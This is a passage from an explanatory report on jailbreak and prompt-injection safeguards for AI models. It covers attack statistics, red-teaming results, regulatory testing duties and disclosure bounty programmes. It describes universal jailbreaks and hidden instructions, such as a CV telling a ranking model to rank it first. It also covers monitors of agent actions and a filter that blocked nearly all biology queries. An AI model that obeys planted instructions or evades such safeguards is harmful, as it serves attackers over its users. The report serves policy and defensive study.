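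The trade-off has since eased a little. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models that followed in September, notes that Anthropic widened the safety margin for cybersecurity again, but that false positives were less of a problem than at Fable 5's launch. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Why repeated attempts matter

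A safeguard that rarely fails can still give way to someone who keeps trying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt at a jailbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company notices and closes the account after 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. But an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63%, so companies try to link related accounts and sometimes check identities.

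Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a hopeless idea will succeed less often. Either way, a filter that blocks 99.9% of attempts protects much less if nobody is monitoring the other layers. Anthropic therefore aims to make universal jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

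### Anthropic's own measurements

The most detailed published test of classifiers comes from the company that built them. Cunningham and colleagues invited outside red-teamers to look for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid bounties for results. A language model graded each answer against a list of details a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. The team called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got such answers to more than five of the eight questions.

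They tested four successive designs:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
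| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final design. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

The cost clearly fell, but there is only weak evidence that the final design is more robust than the one before it. At the third system's rate of discovery, red-teamers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one high-risk vulnerability about 48% of the time by chance. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time.

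The paper also shows that bounty programmes can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants found none in the third system, but experts working outside the programme found one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Participants may have missed one in the fourth system too.

A jailbreak can also make a model less competent, which gives some protection. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Developers should not count on this protection, because the *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer research in which this loss of competence disappears as models become more capable.

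### What outside experts have broken

UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it had examined up to December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records progress. For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours in half a year. Jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Differences in models' scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Davies credits the gains to engineering effort, which would explain why they are largest where companies have worked hardest.

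Skilled testers can still break safeguards quickly. In April 2026, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

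The pattern continued with the next model, GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, reports that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and blocked those particular attacks before release.

Fable 5 held up better in the tests Anthropic reported at launch. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that, soon after the launch, an outside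 hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Company tests and government tests use different questions, attackers and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on several companies' models in June and July 2026.

For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI collected 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. FAR.AI tested them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber.

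To save money, FAR.AI first tested each combination on eight requests per field. Combinations that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it worked on at least 54 of a field's 72 requests (75%).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
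|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber field alone cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard's prices are useful for comparing models, but they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they do not show what a jailbreak would cost a criminal who starts from nothing.

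The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be caused by the method. FAR.AI checked its automated judges against human labels on 600 answers. The judges missed about 24% of real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of failed attempts as successes, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. A new version does not always have stronger safeguards. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where the expert had found ten for Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in the other four fields.

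If a test of 1,000 random combinations finds none that work, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Out of 100 million combinations, that would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they are expensive to run, although they are among the most effective against well-defended models. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, though UK AISI had found one in six hours two months earlier. OpenAI's updates in between may explain some of the difference, but a determined expert is also a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks. FAR.AI tested only chat, although a cyber jailbreak could do the most damage in agents.

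Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, so the table describes the market as it was in July 2026.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI proposes turning the test into an industry-wide benchmark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. A model meets the standard if none of the listed kinds of jailbreak, alone or in easily found combinations, can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Passing shows only that the model resists common attacks. Every defence needed is publicly documented and already in use at more than one leading developer, so a company whose model fails has left out protection that its competitors have.

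*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models most need expensive testing. It argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards limits how safe the public is.

The standard sets no limit on how many harmless requests a developer may block. Fable 5 passed the biology tests in mid-July 2026, while a filter was blocking almost all biology queries. Anthropic relaxed that filter about three weeks later. A government that adopted the standard without also limiting false positives would reward companies for blocking whole subjects.

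### Prompt injection

Several of the layers above do little against prompt injection. Action against accounts doesn't reach the attacker, who is not the customer. A classifier that looks for content about weapons or hacking has nothing to detect when the hidden text is an ordinary instruction, such as one to forward an email.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully prevented. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which attackers typed commands into forms meant for names or addresses. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models can't use that fix because they take in both as a single stream of text.

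Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from its builder and user over text it finds elsewhere. This training appears to help. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 has the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to these attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither statement includes the attackers' success rate, which a company would need to decide whether to give an agent access to its mailboxes.

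Even a very low attack success rate would be a problem at scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence stops 99.9% of hidden instructions and that the agents using it encounter a million of them in a month. A thousand attacks would still succeed, and the attacker might only have put the same text on many web pages.

The more dependable approach is to limit what a deceived agent can do. An agent that only summarises email does not need permission to send it. An agent that does need to send email can be required to ask the user before writing to a new address, or can lose the ability to send anything once it has read a page from an unknown source. These limits work even when the model has been fooled, as long as ordinary software enforces them rather than the model.

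Monitoring can add another check. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity the user does not seem to have authorised. It built them mainly to catch the model misbehaving on its own, but an agent following a stranger's instructions could trigger them too. When a classifier stops an action in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. For customers who connect through their own software, the task stops. Each interruption makes the agent less convenient, and users who have to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading what they approve.

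## Duties to test models by attacking them

Nearly all the measurements above come from tests that a company chose to run or agreed to allow. Several governments have tried to require such testing, or at least to get companies to promise it in writing. But "red-teaming" can refer to very different exercises. If a law required the publisher from the earlier example to red-team its chatbot, the publisher could ask three employees to attack it for an hour or hire specialists for two months, and truthfully report either as red-teaming.

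Like a rule that a model be "robust", a testing duty means little until someone settles which harms count, how long the attackers may try and who judges their success. Four other points need settling too:

- Who does the testing. The developer's own staff know the system best, but they also want the product to ship on time.
- How much access the testers get. They may have an ordinary account, or a version of the model with some safeguards switched off.
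- Who sees the results. It could be the company alone, a regulator or the public.
- What happens after a bad result. The developer might have to repair the model, delay its release, pay a fine or do nothing.

The main American and European rules differ in whether they bind anyone and in whether they apply yet.

| Rule | Binding on developers? | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
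| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes, as to reporting test results | Developers of the largest models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | No, but signing it is one way to comply with Article 55 | Providers that sign | In use |
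| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Large developers of the most advanced models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large developers of the most advanced models | Applies from January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Developers that choose to take part | Framework complete but unpublished |
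| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | No | The six companies that signed | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

### The first American definition

In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) brought red-teaming into federal policy, defining it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws included discriminatory answers, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. The order directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines for such tests and required developers of the largest models to report their results to the government, but it did not specify how much testing they had to do.

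President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and the reporting duty ended with it. Researchers still use the order's definition as the standard example of a vague testing rule.

### Europe's duty to test

The strongest testing duty now in force is *Article 55* of the EU AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if they carry "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes with the most capable models and could affect the whole European market, public health or public safety. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

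The article gives few details about that testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market, and that the testers may be internal or independent "as appropriate". Neither text sets a minimum number of testing hours or a maximum success rate for attacks. The provider must reduce the risks it finds, and the AI Office decides whether it has done enough. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Confidentiality rules cover the documents the office obtains, so the public may never learn what the testers found.

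The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies more of the detail. Article 55 lets providers rely on the code until Europe has a formal technical standard. The code is optional, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

The code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

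- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

It also expects safeguards to withstand jailbreaks. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process or they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They send a report to the AI Office when they release the model and, for their most capable models, generally update it at least every six months.

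### Europe's duty to be robust

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* covers a different group of products, high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, along with AI built into products such as medical devices. They must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, providers need measures, "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples.

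The passage fits some attacks on language models. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction in white text in their CV to rank it first. The applicant is an outsider who has designed an input to cause a wrong ranking, which is close to what the article describes. A jailbreak of a general chatbot fits much less well, because the answer may contain no mistake and the chatbot is not ordinarily a high-risk system.

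Article 15 does not expressly require red-teaming, but a provider would struggle to show that its system resists attacks without attacking it. Because the article gives no measure of robustness, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identifies shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and tries to connect their legal terms with those used by machine learning researchers.

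Article 15 does not apply yet, mainly because the technical standards that companies would need to prove compliance were not ready. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, an amending law of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amending law did not change Article 55.

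The same amendment created a ban that applies more directly to jailbreaks, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to make such material. A provider also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this. Providers must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

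The ban, as Cooley summarises it, does not explicitly require testing. But a company that has never attacked its own image generator cannot know whether users can repeatedly get past its safeguards. A rule of this kind holds the provider responsible for the result and lets it choose how to test. This avoids rewarding companies for testing only for show, but regulators will still have to decide what "reliably" means when nobody can make safeguards perfect.

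### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risk but gives them considerable freedom to decide what to do. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it uses outside parties to check its assessments and safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of those assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

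A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with California's law by saying so. The law has more force once a company has made a commitment, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. This gives companies some reason to promise little, although customers, journalists and competitors can read what they promised.

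New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, after amendments negotiated between the governor and the legislature. Both laws may not last long in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that members of Congress from both parties had drafted a bill to temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

Federal testing depends on the companies' consent. In May 2026 the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a more elaborate procedure.

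The order required several agencies to develop a classified method for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

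A test of cyber abilities doesn't measure how well a model resists jailbreaks. A model that is only fairly good at breaking into networks may be much easier to trick into doing so than a more capable one. The order calls for a test of cyber abilities but does not mention resistance to jailbreaks. Officials may have added a test of safeguards when they worked out the details, but outsiders can't check. In August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the framework on time and would not say what was in it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, added that only selected companies would know the details, and that they could choose whether to take part.

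Keeping some of this secret may be justified, since developers could train a model to do badly on a published exam, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry American officials. Ropes & Gray object that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. They also doubt that the scheme will stay voluntary in practice, because companies that decline may face informal pressure once their competitors join.

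The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on paper. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with the president on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
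2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

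In December each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet by 31 January as well.

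The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. Stan (2026) also notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The four layers do not require an auditor to attack the model. One firm might spend weeks trying to break the safeguards, while another might confirm that the company has a written procedure and a person in charge of it, and both could report that the controls were working.

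### "Security theater"

The best-known criticism of red-teaming as a policy tool is that its advocates do not agree on what it is. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also surveyed the research literature and read comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST about the Biden order.

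In some exercises, testers looked for one specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while in others they looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Testers given the broader task sometimes still searched narrowly. With limited time, they kept returning to subjects where they could easily get a bad answer, and harder subjects could go untested.

Some companies picked experts as testers, some recruited members of the public or paid online workers, and some used other language models. Experts usually had more time, and a few could use versions of the model without its safeguards. These choices affected which weaknesses testers found. Many non-experts with half an hour each are good at finding common failures, but they are unlikely to find an attack that takes a chemist a week to develop.

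The organisers followed no standard for what they published either. Only three of the six published examples of harmful output, and one released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks. Others withheld details because publishing them could help attackers. That is a fair reason, but withholding the details leaves outsiders unable to judge the work.

Feffer and colleagues conclude from this that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. A regulator who hears that a model "has undergone red-teaming" may stop asking questions, although the statement can be true of almost any amount of testing and any result.

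Despite their criticism, Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and that the term is useful as a broad label. They relied on what companies had disclosed about tests of models that are now several generations old. Their evidence shows that the practice lacked a standard, but not that the tests missed serious flaws. Europe's code has since settled some of the questions they raised, such as which risks to cover and when to use outside testers. The American arrangements of 2026 leave most of these questions to the companies or keep the answers secret.

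Their remedy is a list of questions for the organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, for example, the organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, what threat they are considering and how much risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should record what the exercise cost, who will make the repairs and how anyone will check that they work.

### The judge can change the result

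Even if a law set a precise limit, such as allowing attacks to succeed no more than 3% of the time, someone would still have to decide which attacks had succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest borrowed one or left the decision to the software that judged the attacks.

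To test how much this matters, the team ran an automated attack on two older open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and collected 1,040 answers. One researcher labelled every answer by hand, and eight automated judges from the earlier papers assessed the same answers. One judge only looked for phrases that signal a refusal. Others were classifiers or language models with instructions about what to count.

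According to the human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference that could be due to chance. One classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% for Llama 3, and another gave 7.7%. The same answers from Llama 3 would therefore pass or fail the hypothetical 3% limit depending on which classifier the tester used. The two classifiers also gave different results for which model was safer.

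Some of the disagreement came from plain mistakes. The classifier behind the 7.7% figure often flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other disagreements were about what counts as harm. A model asked for fake news might write an absurd story that no reader would believe, which does what the user asked but hardly endangers anyone. The cutoff for success also made a difference. When one judge rated answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

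Larger differences remained when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack, which alters the model itself, and all eight judges rated it far more successful. On the weaker attack, the judges all agreed about 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as real successes. Few attacks succeed against a well-defended model, so borderline answers can decide its score, and a legal threshold would most need to separate the best-defended models.

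The study used small, old models and one human annotator, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. Its finding that judges disagree is more durable because the disagreement comes from their criteria and mistakes.

### The instructions can change it too

What testers find also depends on what organisers tell them to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, such as length, whether they gave examples and whether they defined harm.

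They then ran an experiment with an AI model as the attacker. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Everything else about the attacker stayed the same.

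Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they named a specific example. These averages differ only modestly, but on the most heavily guarded of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with a broad description to about 5% with the narrower ones, apparently because naming a notorious danger triggered the model's refusals. A company could therefore make its model look safer by telling testers exactly which dangerous thing to ask for.

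Instructions that included worked examples led to more successful attacks (21.7% compared with 14.4%), while instructions that defined harm led to fewer (15.1% compared with 18.7%). These two comparisons are weaker evidence because the five original texts also differed in other ways.

The kind of harm tested affected the success of attacks almost as much as the model did. Switching to another kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for switching to another model. Yet all the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation between attacks. The testers were also programs, and people may follow instructions more loosely or ignore them when they notice something interesting.

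The researchers write that a testing exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", a limit that applies directly to rules that list particular harms. In the study, psychological harm was easier to draw out than physical harm at every level of detail. The Accord's list of named risks omits psychological harm and concentrates on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and models that break into systems. A company could therefore test thoroughly against that list and never examine the subject where its model is weakest.

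### What a passed test shows

A minimum amount of effort would rule out the hour before lunch. It also makes a clean result easier to interpret. Suppose a team would need T hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and is equally likely to find it in any hour of work. Its chance of finding one within h hours is

1 − e^(−h/T)

If a team would need 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak, it has an 18% chance of finding it in a 20-hour test, 63% in a 100-hour test, and 95% in a 300-hour test. As a rule of thumb, a team that finds nothing can be about 95% confident that the average time it would need is more than a third of the time it spent.

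The result holds only for that team, or for attackers with similar skill and access. By this formula, the clean 1,000-hour bug bounty on Fable 5 described earlier suggests an average of more than about 330 hours for people like its participants. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round. A rule based on hours of testing therefore has to specify who does the testing, or companies will hire the cheapest testers available.

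Independent testers are often proposed because they have less reason than developers to stop when the results look good. Feffer and colleagues (2024) cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should commission outside red teams before releasing powerful models. But a tester that the company selects and pays, as with the Accord's auditors, may hope to be hired again. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping a list of qualified firms, assigning them itself or having a public body such as UK AISI repeat some of the work. Outsiders also need time to learn a system that its developers already understand. Europe's code keeps both internal and external testers.

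A duty to report the test method would help readers tell a hard test from an easy one. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the criterion for harm, the judge's exact instructions and version, and the score that counts as a success. They also recommend checking the judge against a sample labelled by people, and suggest reporting results from more than one judge when a comparison is close. The 2026 study of instructions recommends reporting the testers' instructions as well. If publishing the wording would help attackers, the company can describe its main features in public and show the full text to a regulator, which Article 55's confidentiality rules already make possible.

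Standard tests make companies easier to compare, but developers can train against a fixed list of attacks, and real attackers will not keep to it. The duty could therefore have two parts. Every model would face the same common attacks, as in FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard, and experts would then spend a set number of hours trying any attacks they chose. The common attacks would catch basic problems the developer had neglected, and the experts' attacks would give some idea of what a skilled new attacker might do.

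The penalty also needs careful design, because a company that can be fined when testers find a jailbreak has a reason to hire testers who won't find any. Feffer and colleagues (2024) relay an older warning from two specialists, Wood and Duggan, that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. A law can avoid this by penalising companies that skip the test, conceal its results or leave a serious flaw unrepaired, rather than those that merely discover one. For the gravest dangers, regulators may still want the power to hold back a release. The company would then have something to lose from an honest test, which is the strongest reason to let someone else choose the testers.

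Even a good test covers only the version tested, and attackers keep publishing new methods. For example, UK AISI could not check the final version of GPT-5.5 after OpenAI's repairs. Repeating every test after each small adjustment would be slow and expensive. A workable rule would require a short retest after any change to the safeguards, and a full retest when the model gains important new abilities or someone reports a credible universal jailbreak. Europe's six-monthly reports set an outer limit on the time between tests for signatories' most capable models, but six months is a long time in this field. Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 in less than that.

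## How outside researchers report jailbreaks

Customers, academics and hobbyists keep finding jailbreaks after a model's release, including some that the developer's own testers missed. The developer needs to know about these jailbreaks to fix them. Decades ago, software companies developed a routine for handling reports of security flaws, called coordinated disclosure. AI companies have adopted parts of it, but it is harder to follow for jailbreaks because they differ from software flaws.

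### How it works for software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a clinic's booking software lets any patient read other patients' records. The researcher privately sends the maker the steps to reproduce the problem. The maker confirms it, fixes the code and releases an update. The researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo, and publishes the details once customers have had a chance to install the update. If the maker does nothing, the researcher may publish anyway when the embargo ends, so the maker has a reason to hurry.

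One flaw can affect products from many companies. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports, coordinated fixes with the affected companies and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

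Anthropic uses a similar timetable when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* gives a target of 30 days for publishing details of the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, though the date also depends on when a patch comes out.

### Finding someone to tell

Suppose a microbiologist finds a way of wording requests that gets a chatbot to answer almost any forbidden question about biological weapons. Whether she can report it through a proper channel depends on which company made the chatbot.

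In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta left jailbreaks out of any disclosure programmes they had. Barton-Cooper has found several universal jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, the group behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*.

Google told users to report bad answers inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, neither of which had room to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI gave an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

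OpenAI and Anthropic run several programmes each, and most of them exclude the microbiologist's finding. These were the main ones in 2026:

| Programme | What it accepts | Top payment | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
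| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None | Anyone |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology, starting with GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection and other harmful behaviour by agents | $7,500 | Open to the public |
| OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty | Ordinary software flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |

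According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a test version of the company's newest model, with its classifiers switched on. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, which it judges using an unpublished scoring guide. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt that would get answers to five biology questions in a new chat without setting off the moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

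Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026. It runs on HackerOne, a website many companies use to receive reports of flaws. A trick that only makes the model reveal its system prompt does not count, since Anthropic publishes those prompts.

OpenAI (2026) set up its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that do not fit the usual definition of a security flaw. The program accepts a prompt injection if the attacker's text takes over a victim's agent at least half the time. Quinn, on the technology news site DIGIT, reported a top payment of $7,500.

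### Whether the rewards are high enough

A bounty has to compete with what a criminal might pay for the same jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company hires firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and may raise its bounties if universal jailbreaks turn out to be worth more than it offers.

In that report, Anthropic calculated the hourly pay its bounty offered a skilled tester. The maximum bounty was then $26,000, which comes to $520 an hour if finding a good universal jailbreak takes 50 hours. The current maximum of $35,000 would raise that to $700.

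But those figures leave out everyone who finds nothing. The 50 hours come from a public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions and only four answered all eight. At the same odds, a $35,000 prize for each winner would average about $413 across the 339. A professional would probably need another reason to take part, such as a salary or the chance to publish.

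Researchers can earn more for reporting ordinary software flaws than for reporting jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI had more than quadrupled typical rewards for all but minor flaws. The new maximum is over three times what OpenAI pays for a universal biology jailbreak. Testers can also earn money from prize contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, described one with $300,000 in prizes for people who jailbreak leading companies' models.

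### What the confidentiality agreements forbid

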